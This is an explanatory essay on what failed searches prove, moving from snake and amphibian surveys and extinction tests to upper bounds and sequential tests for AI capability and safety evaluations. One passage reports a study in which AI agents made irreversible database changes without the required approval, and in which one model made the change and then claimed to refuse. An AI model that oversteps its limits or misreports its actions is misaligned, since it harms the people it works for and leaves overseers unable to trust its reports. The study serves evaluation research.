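To learn how often a visit finds snakes that are present, a researcher needs to know which sites have snakes, but the survey is supposed to discover that. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) gets around this with repeat visits. If a surveyor finds the species at a site even once, the site is occupied, so every blank visit there was a miss. The pattern of finds and misses at these sites shows how large p is.

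Their occupancy model estimates p together with ψ, the probability that a site is occupied. Write 1 for a find and 0 for a blank visit. A site with the record 01010 must be occupied, and the probability of its record is

ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)p(1 − p)

A site with the record 00000 may be occupied, with five misses in a row, or it may be empty:

ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ)

Multiplying these probabilities across all sites gives the likelihood of the whole survey, and the researcher chooses the values of ψ and p that maximize it. Both can vary with measured conditions, such as habitat for ψ and temperature for p.

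MacKenzie and colleagues tried the model on records from volunteers who listened for calling frogs and toads at wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%. The model's estimate of occupancy was 49%, or about four more sites, though the standard error was large, at about 13 percentage points. The gap was wider in the Amazonian palms, where researchers found bugs in 24% of the trees and estimated that 59% had them.

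In simulations, the model gave good estimates when p was at least 0.3 and surveyors made at least five visits. MacKenzie and colleagues warn against trusting an estimate of ψ close to 1 when p is below 0.15 and there are fewer than seven visits, because it is then very hard to tell an empty site from one where the surveyors missed the species. The method is therefore least reliable for the targets that are hardest to find. It also can't count animals that never turn up.

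To learn about those animals, researchers need targets whose presence they can confirm independently. They can plant dummies, mark every animal in a fenced plot, or fit animals with radio tags, then send out searchers who don't know where the targets are. Testers of AI models can do something similar with a model that they know has the capability. *Use of visual surveys and radiotelemetry reveals sources of detection bias* (2020) describes a study on Guam in which one team tracked radio-tagged brown treesnakes while another searched by eye. The study aimed to separate availability bias, where the snake is out of view, from perception bias, where it is in view but the searcher overlooks it. Robert Reed, one of the researchers, concluded that the low detection rates were mainly due to the snakes' behaviour and not the searchers' ability, according to the Ecological Society of America's *New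 Study Provides Insights for Detecting the Invasive Brown Treesnake* (2020). If so, searching at the times and places where the snakes come into view will help more than better eyesight or brighter lamps.

Some searchers are more likely than others to find the target. In *Designing biosurveillance using target analysis for a cryptic invasive species*, Nafus, Viernes and colleagues (2026) found that people who trained continuously to look for treesnakes detected, on average, twice as many well-hidden reptiles as people with no training. Among trained searchers, those who were better at detecting lizards also found more snakes. This is useful on an island with no snakes, where managers can't measure how well a team finds snakes but can count the lizards it finds.

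When researchers can't measure p, they often use a value from another place, year or species. This is risky even between similar animals. In *When Is a Species Declining?*, detection probability per visit in reptile surveys ranged from 0.25 for the sand lizard to 0.91 for the slow-worm. A surveyor who used the slow-worm's figure for sand lizards and stopped after two visits would expect to miss them less than 1% of the time, but would miss them 56% of the time.

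### The treesnake on Rota

Brown treesnakes reached Guam shortly after the Second World War and wiped out most of its native forest birds. In September 2014, a trap near the seaport on Rota, a snake-free Pacific island, caught a young treesnake. The snake could have been a lone stowaway or a member of a new population. A response team searched 639 km of transect within 47 hectares around the port and found no others.

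Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, calculated what that failure ruled out. They took their detection rate from a fenced five-hectare plot on Guam, where researchers had marked all 117 snakes. A standard night's search there covered 5.94 km and had a 7% chance of finding any particular snake, so it found about eight. For Rota they halved the rate to 3.5%, because snakes there would have more prey and well-fed snakes are less active.

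The Rota search amounted to about 108 standard nights. If Rota had as many snakes per hectare as the plot, about 24, the team could have expected about 440 sightings, and at 0.16 snakes per hectare, about three. If sightings are independent and λ are expected, the chance of having none is e^(−λ), which is about 5% when λ is 3. So the search had about a 95% chance of finding at least one snake at a density of 0.16 per hectare, or about 7.5 snakes in the search area, and a higher chance at higher densities.

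This is much more informative than a report that the team searched hard and found nothing. But it doesn't rule out a very small population, which may be enough to start an invasion. Guam's snakes descend from at most ten founders, and perhaps from a single pregnant female. On the same figures, the Rota search had only about a one in three chance of finding a lone snake.

The halving was also an assumption, not based on any measurement from Rota. Yackel Adams and colleagues therefore reported results for a range of rates. At the lowest rate, 1%, they could rule out with 95% confidence only populations of about 27 or more snakes.

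### Rates from places where the target is common

Researchers usually measure detection probability where the species is common, because they can get enough data there, and then apply the estimate where the species is rare or missing. This overstates the sensitivity of the search even if each individual is equally easy to find in both places. Suppose a visit has a 5% chance of finding any particular newt. In a pond with 20 newts, a visit has a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and three visits give 95% sensitivity. In a pond with two newts, the chance per visit is just under 10%, and reaching 95% sensitivity takes 30 visits.

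*Population Size Influences Amphibian Detection Probability* reports that detection probability depends on abundance in amphibians, and Nafus and colleagues found that the detection probability of treesnakes in visual surveys on Guam fell as the snakes became less abundant. The calculation for Rota accounts for there being fewer snakes to find, because it multiplies a rate per snake by a density. It doesn't account for searchers becoming less alert when they hardly ever see a snake. Yackel Adams and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect experienced searchers to be less affected.

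Animals may also behave differently in a new place. In late 2020 a fisherman reported treesnakes on Cocos Island, a 33-hectare island 2.5 km off Guam, and searchers confirmed a population there. Wildlife officers had already set surveillance traps baited with dead mice and rats on the island but had never caught a snake. USGS acknowledged that the population would have remained unknown without reports from local residents.

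In *Limitations of invasive snake control tools*, Siers, Nafus and colleagues then tested Guam's standard methods on Cocos. They caught one snake in 10,553 trap nights, about half with live mice as lures. They also put out 1,250 carrion baits and recorded no snake taking any of them. Over roughly the same months, people walking the trails at night with headlamps saw 31 snakes.

If nobody had searched by eye, the empty traps would have been persuasive evidence that there were no snakes. One trapping effort on Guam with mouse lures caught 0.3 snakes per 100 trap nights, and trapping in other areas of Guam has caught 4 to 9. Even at a rate of 0.3, the 5,345 trap nights with live mice should have caught about 16 snakes. The chance of catching none would have been about one in nine million by the formula used for Rota.

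Low snake numbers don't explain why traps and baits failed on Cocos. On a part of Guam where baiting had reduced the population, searchers saw snakes even less often than on Cocos, yet about 20% of baits there attracted a snake. Siers and colleagues argue that the snakes on Cocos ignored traps and baits because the island was full of live geckos and birds. They didn't test this explanation directly. If they are right, the same methods could fail on any newly invaded island where prey is still plentiful, which is where managers most need to know whether snakes are present.

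### Animals that hardly ever turn up

A camera on Cocos recorded a large treesnake probing a trap for eight minutes, then leaving. If some individuals avoid a device every time they meet it, even an accurate average detection probability is misleading.

Suppose 80% of snakes have a 41% chance of being seen on each visit and the other 20% have a 1% chance. The average is 33%, the same as for the Jersey snakes with 95 refuges. If a site has one snake, and the surveyor doesn't know which type it is, the chances of missing it are:

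| Visits | Chance of a miss, from the average | Actual chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 7 | 6% | 21% |
| 15 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 30 | Less than 0.001% | 15% |

The first few visits find most of the easy snakes. After that, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 20% that are almost invisible, and further visits reduce it very slowly. Using the average detection probability, the formula gives eight visits for 95% sensitivity, but the surveyor needs 138. A different method would help more than extra visits, provided it finds the snakes that the old one misses.

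Yackel Adams and colleagues argue that this kind of variation didn't matter much on Rota, because the team was trying to find any snake, not the last one. They are largely right. If a fifth of the snakes had been impossible to see and the rest correspondingly easier to see, the chance of missing all 7.5 would have risen only from about 5% to about 6%. When several snakes are present, at least one is likely to be easy to find. An eradication team looking for the last survivors can't rely on this, because it has already removed the snakes that were easy to find.

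They also say that the argument fails if a new population as a whole differs from the one used to estimate the detection rate. Something like this seems to have happened with the traps on Cocos. If every snake ignores the traps, it doesn't help that there are many of them.

### Visits that fail together

Several visits can also miss the birds for the same reason. *Applied Raptor Ecology* gives the example of a pair whose nest fails early in the season. The adults may then leave or become less conspicuous, so every later visit is less likely to find them. If they leave, the site's status has changed during the survey, but if they stay and are only less conspicuous, a surveyor who assumes the usual detection rate for the later visits will be too confident that the site is unoccupied.

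Let c be the probability that something makes every visit useless, such as a cold spring that keeps the animals underground. The chance of a miss is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

With c = 10% and p = 0.33, seven visits miss the target about 15% of the time, compared with 6% under the simple formula. More visits in the same spring cannot bring the miss rate below 10%. Similarly, prompts in an AI test can fail together if they are variants of one another.

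A surveyor who suspects a shared cause should therefore vary whatever the visits have in common, such as the season, the method or the observer. On Cocos, walking the trails with headlamps for a few months revealed more than another ten thousand trap nights would have.

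## What a run of failures rules out

The search on Rota couldn't show that the island had no treesnakes, but it did show that a population above a certain size was very unlikely. Similarly, when an AI model repeatedly fails a task, testers can rule out a high success rate but not a low one. The lowest rate they can rule out depends on the number of attempts and on how much risk of error they accept.

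### The upper bound after zero successes

A model that succeeds on a fraction p of independent attempts will fail all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as p rises. At some rate it reaches α, and the testers can reject every rate above that one. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for p gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

After 20 failures in 20 attempts, with α at 5%, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 13.9%. A model with a higher rate would have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

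When n is large, the bound is close to −ln α / n. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the 95% upper bound after n failures is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

The rule errs on the side of caution, and by a lot when n is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it only for samples of more than 30. For 90% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* prefers an exact expression for early trials of new treatments, partly because it lets researchers choose a confidence level other than 95%.

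Drug companies use the rule of three when nobody in their trials had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how, if a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale, companies following regulatory guidance still calculate its frequency as 3/n, which can make it look more common than it is. A drug tested on 3,000 people would get a figure of 1 in 1,000 even if the true risk were 1 in 100,000. The bound is the highest rate consistent with the data, and it is a poor estimate of the rate itself.

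A bound for zero events is also of little use if a few events are likely anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the investigators could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a population, so they added a comparison group. Testers of AI models have a similar problem when a model can succeed by guessing.

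### Allowing a few successes

The 29-attempt test permits no successes, so it will miss the absence in many models that lack the capability. A model with a true success rate of 2%, far below the 10% threshold, will still succeed at least once 44% of the time.

Testers can allow one success if they run more attempts. At a rate of 10%, the chance of at most one success in n attempts is

0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

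This first drops below 5% at n = 46. The table continues the calculation by giving the chance that a model passes at each of three true rates.

| Test | True rate 10% | True rate 5% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 29 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| At most 1 in 46 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| At most 2 in 61 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |
| At most 3 in 76 | 4.7% | 47% | 93% |
| At most 4 in 89 | 5.0% | 54% | 97% |

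The risk of a false absence stays at or just below 5% throughout, while the risk of a missed absence for the model with a true rate of 2% falls from 44% to 3%. Absence is harder to establish for models nearer the threshold. Even with 89 attempts, testers will fail to declare absence for nearly half of the models with a true rate of 5%.

The number of attempts needed grows quickly as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 1%, a test that permits no successes takes 299 attempts, and *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a model with a true success rate of 0.5% would pass it only 22% of the time.

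In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose this kind of test for dangerous-capability evaluations. The null hypothesis is that the success rate is at least p₀, and they derive exact tests and power curves for any number of attempts and successes. They also apply their methods to published evaluations and find that several widely cited ones that reported a capability as absent had too little power at the thresholds their policy claims implied. For example, a developer who makes 50 attempts can't rule out a success rate of 1%, because even 50 failures leave an upper bound of 5.8%.

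### Clean results on safety benchmarks

Kaur has worked out how often a model would get through a safety benchmark with no harmful answers at all, for several true harm rates:

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
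| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, that is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100. But most models with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would also pass this test, and they would give about a thousand harmful answers per million such prompts.

Kaur also checked whether eight widely used test suites were large enough to detect that one model's harm rate was half another's. At an assumed rate of 1%, the chance of detecting this difference ranged from 15% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100, and 80% power would require about 3,700 prompts per model. At an assumed rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

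Setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate is easier than comparing two models. If 299 prompts produce no harmful responses, testers can rule out a harm rate of 1% or more at the 5% level, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts with no harmful responses, which is more than any of the suites contains.

The audit, a preprint, is more informative about the size of the suites than about their quality, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and only the number of prompts differed between suites in the calculation. The suites also measure different things. One tests how often models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

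Some of Kaur's sample sizes are also larger than a claim of absence requires. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards safety at a harm rate of 1%, but this is the number needed to distinguish 1% from 0.5%. A model with a 0.5% rate also gives harmful answers occasionally, so a clean result doesn't separate the two rates well. The same shift takes 230 clean prompts if the alternative is a rate of zero. A developer who claims to have halved the harm rate needs the larger number, while one who claims only that the rate is below 1% can use the upper bound, which involves no second rate.

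### Related prompts and repeated runs

All these figures assume independent attempts. Benchmark authors often write prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard formula from survey sampling. If prompts come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the effective number of prompts is

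n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the number of prompts each family counts for falls from its full size to one. For families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the formula reduces 520 prompts to an effective 153, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.57% to 1.9%.

Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the zero-success formula is only a rough method, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies from family to family. In this example, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%, still twice the original figure, so a developer who ignores the families will claim too much.

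Testers can also miscount by choosing the wrong unit. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an AI model from 2023, reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, and that users are affected by the rate per response. By Kaur's count, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, changing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different expert or random seed.

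A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompt the testers used. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real requests from chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the requests. Because the requests came from ordinary chats, the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

Running the same task repeatedly gives different information from running many tasks once. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models as agents in simulated business software on 20 tasks, with 8 to 32 runs of most tasks. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state to check whether the agent had done irreversible damage. One task required the agent to wait for an advisory board's approval before making a change. Every family of models did damage on this task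 at least once, but no model did damage on every run of any task.

An auditor who runs such a task once will therefore often see nothing wrong. Across 13 pairings of a model with a task on which it sometimes did damage, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time. The figure was 57.5% among models Khurdi had held back to confirm the result, but it comes from only five pairings, which Khurdi considers too few for confirmation.

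The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on 5 of 32 runs of the approval task. At that rate, a single run will show no damage 84% of the time, and an auditor needs about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once. But 32 runs give only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 33%. At the low end, the auditor would need about 55 runs. Khurdi also designed the tasks to produce damage some of the time, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such damage is in ordinary use.

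In 12 of Khurdi's 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the unapproved change and then output a refusal. A tester who read only the transcripts would have counted no damage in 16 runs and calculated an upper bound of 17%, but the databases showed damage in 75% of the runs. The formula for the bound assumes that the scoring catches every success. If it catches only half of them, the bound roughly doubles. If it catches none, no number of runs can rule out any success rate.

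### Stopping early

Suppose testers plan 29 attempts at a threshold of 10%, and the model succeeds once. They may then extend the test to 46 attempts and allow the one success. Either test alone has a false-absence risk below 5%, but a model with a true rate of 10% now has two chances to pass, so the risk rises to 7.2%. If the testers would also extend the test to 61 attempts after a second success, the risk reaches 9%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a researcher who checks the p-value after every observation, and can continue indefinitely, is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

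Sequential tests let testers look as often as they like without this problem. Abraham Wald published the oldest, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in 1945. The testers pick a second rate that they would accept as absence, such as 2%. After each attempt they update a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a rate of 2% divided by their probability at 10%. The ratio starts at 1. A failure multiplies it by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and a success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. The testers declare absence if the ratio reaches 20 and give up if it falls to 1/20.

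This limits the risk of falsely claiming absence to 5%. If the true rate is 10%, the ratio stays the same on average from one attempt to the next (0.9 × 0.98/0.90 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1), like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, whenever they choose to stop. If the true rate is above 10%, the risk of a false claim is even lower.

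A model that never succeeds passes this test after 36 attempts, and each success adds 19 or 20 to the number required. A model with a true rate of 2% takes about 55 attempts on average, compared with 89 for the fixed test that passes such a model about as often. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi likewise found that an SPRT needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is truly absent. Some runs will still last longer than 89 attempts. A model that never succeeds also needs seven more attempts than the 29 in the simplest fixed test, because this test allows the run to continue after a success.

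Zhou and colleagues apply the betting idea to audits in which testers choose each new case in light of earlier results, often with only 10 to 50 cases. They test two opposed null hypotheses. The first is that the model performs acceptably on every sufficiently large group of inputs, and the second is that the auditor's strategy will eventually settle on a group where it doesn't. In their experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. Rejecting the second hypothesis means that the model has passed this audit, but it shows that the model is sound in general only if the auditor would have found a bad group had there been one. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming general soundness when the auditor is weak.

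Testers may also worry about kinds of failure they haven't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will produce a new kind of failure. This chance can only fall as testing continues, because each new kind joins the list of known ones. The bound is valid no matter when the testers decide to stop.

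Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 records of coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%. For one failure named in advance, 29 clean sessions would have been enough. The method needs more sessions because new kinds of failure keep turning up early in testing, and each one counts against the claim that few remain. They also prove that if the true chance is only just below the limit, any valid method may take arbitrarily long to confirm it.

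### Several claims of absence at once

Suppose an eradication team has searched all ten zones of an island and is 95% sure that any given zone has no rats. If the zones are independent, the team can be only about 60% sure that the whole island is clear (0.95¹⁰). To be 95% sure of the whole island, it would have to be about 99.5% sure of each zone.

Error rates add up in a similar way when developers test a model for ten capabilities and publish a verdict on each. If the model has all ten, with success rates exactly at the threshold, and each test has a 5% risk of a false absence, the chance of at least one false absence is about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. This lowers the level for each test to 0.5%, so with a threshold of 10%, a verdict of absence requires 51 straight failures instead of 29. The correction makes false absences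 rarer but missed absences more common. A model with a true success rate of 2% would be judged to lack the capability 36% of the time, down from 56%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide this correction and a less strict one named after Simes. Simes's method compares the smallest p-value with α/10, the next smallest with 2α/10, and so on. On its own, it can show that at least one of the ten capabilities is absent, but not which one.

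If the null hypothesis is that the capability is absent, the same correction makes false findings of absence more common. With 20 attempts, a Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises the number of successes needed to reject "below 10%" from five to seven. Testers who treat a failure to reject as a finding of absence would then conclude that a model that succeeded on six of 20 attempts, or 30%, lacks the capability. The correction can therefore hide a dangerous capability, even though researchers usually regard corrections for multiple tests as cautious.

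A developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if they make a single claim, that the model has none of the ten capabilities, and make it only when all ten tests reject presence. If the model does have one of the capabilities, the developer will make this false claim only if the test for that capability wrongly rejects its presence, so the risk is at most 5%.

The 5% is the risk of making the claim when at least one capability is present. This is consistent with the 60% figure for the island, which is how sure the team can be that no zone has rats. That confidence also depends on how likely each zone was to have rats before the search.

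### Which rates a null result counts against

Testers can still learn something when they fail to reject the null hypothesis that a capability is absent. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed an account of what they learn, based on how severely the data have tested a claim. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), she argues that AI auditors are like "error statisticians", who judge a method by how often it would mislead them.

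On her account, a result is good evidence that a rate is below some value if the test would very probably have produced more successes had the rate been that high. The severity of the claim "the rate is below p" is the probability of getting more successes than the testers saw if the true rate were p.

Suppose testers make 100 attempts, with "below 10%" as the null hypothesis. They need 16 successes to reject it, so 3 successes and 15 successes are both null results. But they support very different claims:

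| Claim | Severity after 3 successes | Severity after 15 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is below 5% | 74% | Under 0.1% |
| Rate is below 10% | 99% | 4% |
| Rate is below 15% | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| Rate is below 20% | Over 99.9% | 87% |

The testers have good evidence that the rate is below 10% after 3 successes, but almost none after 15, even though the test failed to reject that hypothesis. Power alone can't distinguish these results, because it depends on the cut-off of 16 and not on how far the result fell below it.

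When there are no successes in n trials, the severity of "the rate is below p" is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is also the search sensitivity at a detection probability of p per trial. Twenty straight failures support "below 20%" with a severity of 99% but "below 1%" with only 18%. Severity reaches 95% for "below 13.9%", which is the exact 95% upper bound. Severity therefore gives the same bound, but a table of severities also shows readers how weak the evidence is for the stronger claims a developer might like to make.

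Mayo treats these figures as descriptions of how the test behaves, not as probabilities that the claims are true, so they depend on how the testers planned the test. One success in 46 attempts supports a success rate below 10% with a severity of 95% if the testers intended to make all 46 attempts regardless of the results. If they would have stopped and declared absence had the first 29 attempts all failed, the severity drops to about 93%. Many Bayesian statisticians reject this adjustment because the 46 results are the same under both plans and, in their view, what the testers would have done with other results is not evidence about the model.

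## From a failed search to a probability of absence

The probability of finding nothing if the target were present differs from the probability that the target is absent given that nothing was found. P-values and upper bounds concern the first. A manager deciding whether to stop laying bait usually wants the second, which also depends on how likely the target was to be absent before the search.

### Testing whether a silence is too long

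For many rare species, the only data are the dates of sightings. In 1993 the statistician Andrew Solow published a test for such records. Its null hypothesis is that the species is still alive, so a false absence is a Type I error.

Suppose people have watched for T years and seen the species n times, most recently in year t. If the species is alive and people see it at a constant rate, each sighting is equally likely to fall anywhere in the T years. The chance that one sighting falls in the first t years is t/T, so the chance that they all do is

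(t/T)ⁿ

If a species was sighted ten times in 60 years, the last time in year 40, the p-value is (40/60)¹⁰, or about 0.017, which is good reason to reject the hypothesis that it survives. With only four sightings, the last also in year 40, the p-value is about 0.20, which is not good reason to reject that hypothesis.

The test has little power when there are few sightings. If a species dies out in year 40, a test in year 60 at the 5% level detects the extinction only 25% of the time after four sightings, but always after eight or more. If the species is last seen in year 40, the result becomes significant in year 54 with ten sightings, in year 85 with four, and in year 800 with one. Solow's example was the Caribbean monk seal, which has very few recorded sightings. According to *Biogeography and taxonomy of extinct and endangered monk seals*, there has been no well-documented sighting since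 1952.

The assumption of a constant rate causes more trouble, because a species usually dwindles before it dies out. Suppose a species has been sighted ten times in 60 years and is still alive, but its sighting rate has halved every decade. About 95% of the expected sightings then fall in the first 40 years, so the chance that all ten do is 61%, compared with 1.7% at a constant rate. The test would wrongly declare such a species extinct 73% of the time. Solow therefore published a second test that lets the sighting rate fall, in *Inferring extinction in a declining population* (1993), and applied it to the black-footed ferret.

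Other tests use only the latest sightings. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, a review of these methods, notes that such tests don't require knowing when observation began, but that one of them has less power than Solow's original test when the sighting rate is constant.

Soto-Azat, Valenzuela-Sánchez and colleagues (2013), in *The Population Decline and Extinction of Darwin's Frogs*, used a test of this kind on the northern Darwin's frog, a Chilean species last recorded in 1980. From the five latest sightings, they estimated that the frog died out in 1982, with a 95% confidence interval of 1980 to 2000. They also searched 66 sites in its historical range, including every place with a past record of it, and neither saw nor heard one.

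### The probability that a species is extinct

In *A simple Bayesian method of inferring extinction*, Alroy (2014) objects that such tests give the probability of not having seen a species recently if it is still alive, whereas "any reasonable person" would want the probability that it is extinct, given that nobody has seen it recently.

His method calculates this one time interval after another. Suppose people see a living species in 30% of years, and it has a 5% chance of dying out in any year. After one blank year, the probability that it is extinct is

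0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 7%

Each year's result is the starting point for the next, in which the species, if still alive, again has a 5% chance of dying out. The probability of extinction reaches 50% after five years without a sighting and 95% after 12. After five years, the species therefore still has a 50% chance of being alive, even though a living species would go unseen that long only 17% of the time.

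The result depends heavily on the yearly risk of extinction. Alroy sets this risk by assuming that a species had a 50% chance of dying out by the end of its observed range, roughly the time between its first and last sightings. A range of about 14 years gives the 5% a year used in the example. A range of 70 years gives about 1%, and five years without a sighting then raise the probability of extinction to only 15%.

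Solow had also proposed a Bayesian version of his test, which treats every extinction date in the period as equally likely. If extinction and survival start at even odds, the record of ten sightings leaves a 19% chance that the species is alive, although its p-value was 0.017. The record of four sightings leaves a 56% chance, slightly more than the initial 50%. Knowing that the species survived at least until year 40 raises the chance that it is still alive, and with so few sightings, the following 20 years without one are too weak as evidence to outweigh that.

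Caley and Barry (2014), in *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records*, found a similar gap between the p-value and the probability of absence for red foxes in Tasmania. People found four fox carcasses there between September 2001 and August 2006, and none from then to the end of 2012. If the foxes arrived at the start of 2001, Solow's test gives a p-value just under 0.05, so a researcher using the usual threshold would conclude that they were gone. But Solow's Bayesian version, starting from even odds, gives a probability of about 0.3 that foxes were still there.

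The p-value compares survival with the extinction date that best fits the record, immediately after the last carcass. The record is about 20 times as likely if foxes died out then as if they survived. It is hardly any more likely if they died out in late 2012 than if they survived, and it is impossible if they died out before August 2006. Averaged over every possible extinction date, the record is only about three times as likely if foxes died out as if they survived.

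### The formula for eradications

Eradication teams normally search an area after they stop finding the pest. In *Invasive species eradication*, Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023) review how to turn the results of that search into a probability of absence.

Write q for the prior, the probability before the search that the pest has gone, and S for the search sensitivity. A team can find nothing in two ways. The pest may have gone, which has probability q, or it may have survived and the search missed it, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − S). The probability of absence is the first of these divided by their sum:

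q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − S)] = q / [1 − S(1 − q)]

This assumes that the team never mistakes something else for the pest.

If the team thinks its baiting had an even chance of success, a search with 90% sensitivity that finds nothing raises the probability of absence to 91%. If the prior is 80%, a search with 60% sensitivity gives the same result. To plan a search, the team can rearrange the formula to find the sensitivity it needs for a target probability of absence, A:

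S = (A − q) / [A(1 − q)]

With a prior of 90%, reaching 95% takes a sensitivity of only 53%, while reaching 99% takes 91%.

The 53% search is weaker than "95% sure" makes it sound. Suppose teams bait 1,000 islands, wipe out the rats on 900, and then search every island with 53% sensitivity:

| | Rats survive | Rats gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Search finds rats** | 53 | 0 |
| **Search finds nothing** | 47 | 900 |

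The search finds nothing on 947 islands, and 47 of those have rats, so a team that declares such an island clear is right about 95% of the time. But the search misses the rats on 47 of the 100 islands that have them, so if the null hypothesis is that rats are present, the Type I error rate is 47%, not 5%.

Ramsey and colleagues describe a 95% threshold for the probability of absence as a choice of Type I error rate, and say it means that one in 20 similar attempts would fail to detect survivors. One in 20 is about right as a share of all 1,000 islands, or of the 947 that pass, but the Type I error rate is a share of only the 100 islands with rats.

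The distinction matters most when the prior is wrong. If baiting succeeds on 60% of islands rather than 90%, rats remain on 24% of the islands where the same search finds none. The miss rate is still 47%, but baiting has left rats on more islands.

A search with 95% sensitivity has a 5% Type I error rate, whatever the prior probability of absence. With a prior of 50%, a failed search gives a probability of absence of about 95%, which may be one reason people confuse the two. With a prior of 20%, it gives only 83%.

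### The same formula for ponds

The prior also changes how many visits a surveyor needs. Petitot, Manceau and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, studied amphibians in 49 ponds in southern France. They used a formula that combines the detection probability p with γ, the probability that a pond has the species before anyone visits. To bring the probability of presence down to α, the surveyor needs this many blank visits:

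[ln(α / (1 − α)) − ln(γ / (1 − γ))] / ln(1 − p)

The common midwife toad occupied an estimated 17% of the ponds and the Mediterranean tree frog an estimated 96%. If each visit had a 30% chance of detecting either species where it was present, a surveyor would need four visits without a detection to be 95% sure that a pond had no midwife toads, but 18 to be equally sure that it had no tree frogs. The usual calculation, which uses only search sensitivity, gives nine visits for both.

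Petitot and colleagues found that the prior made little difference in practice, and they reached the same conclusion about how to survey with or without it. They listened for calls, searched by torchlight and netted the ponds. With all three methods on the best date, the estimated detection probability was 83% for one toad species and at least 98% for the other seven species.

### Searching again

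The probability of absence after one search becomes the prior for the next. If the odds start even, one unsuccessful search with 60% sensitivity raises the probability of absence to 71%, a second raises it to 86% and a third to 94%. These figures assume that the searches don't fail for a shared reason.

If the survivors are breeding, each year without a detection is stronger evidence of absence than the last. Ramsey and colleagues describe models that allow for this by assuming that survivors spread over time. Suppose a yearly search has a 10% chance of finding the animals in any one patch they occupy. If they stay in one patch, there is a 66% chance that four yearly searches will all miss them. If they spread to three patches in the second year, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth, the chance that all four searches will miss them falls to 1.5%.

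A long period without detections is therefore better evidence that a fast-breeding pest has gone than that a dwindling native species has. But the argument assumes that any survivors can breed and that searchers can reach the places they spread to. Caley and Barry warn that an invading population may settle where people are less likely to detect it.

### Where the prior comes from

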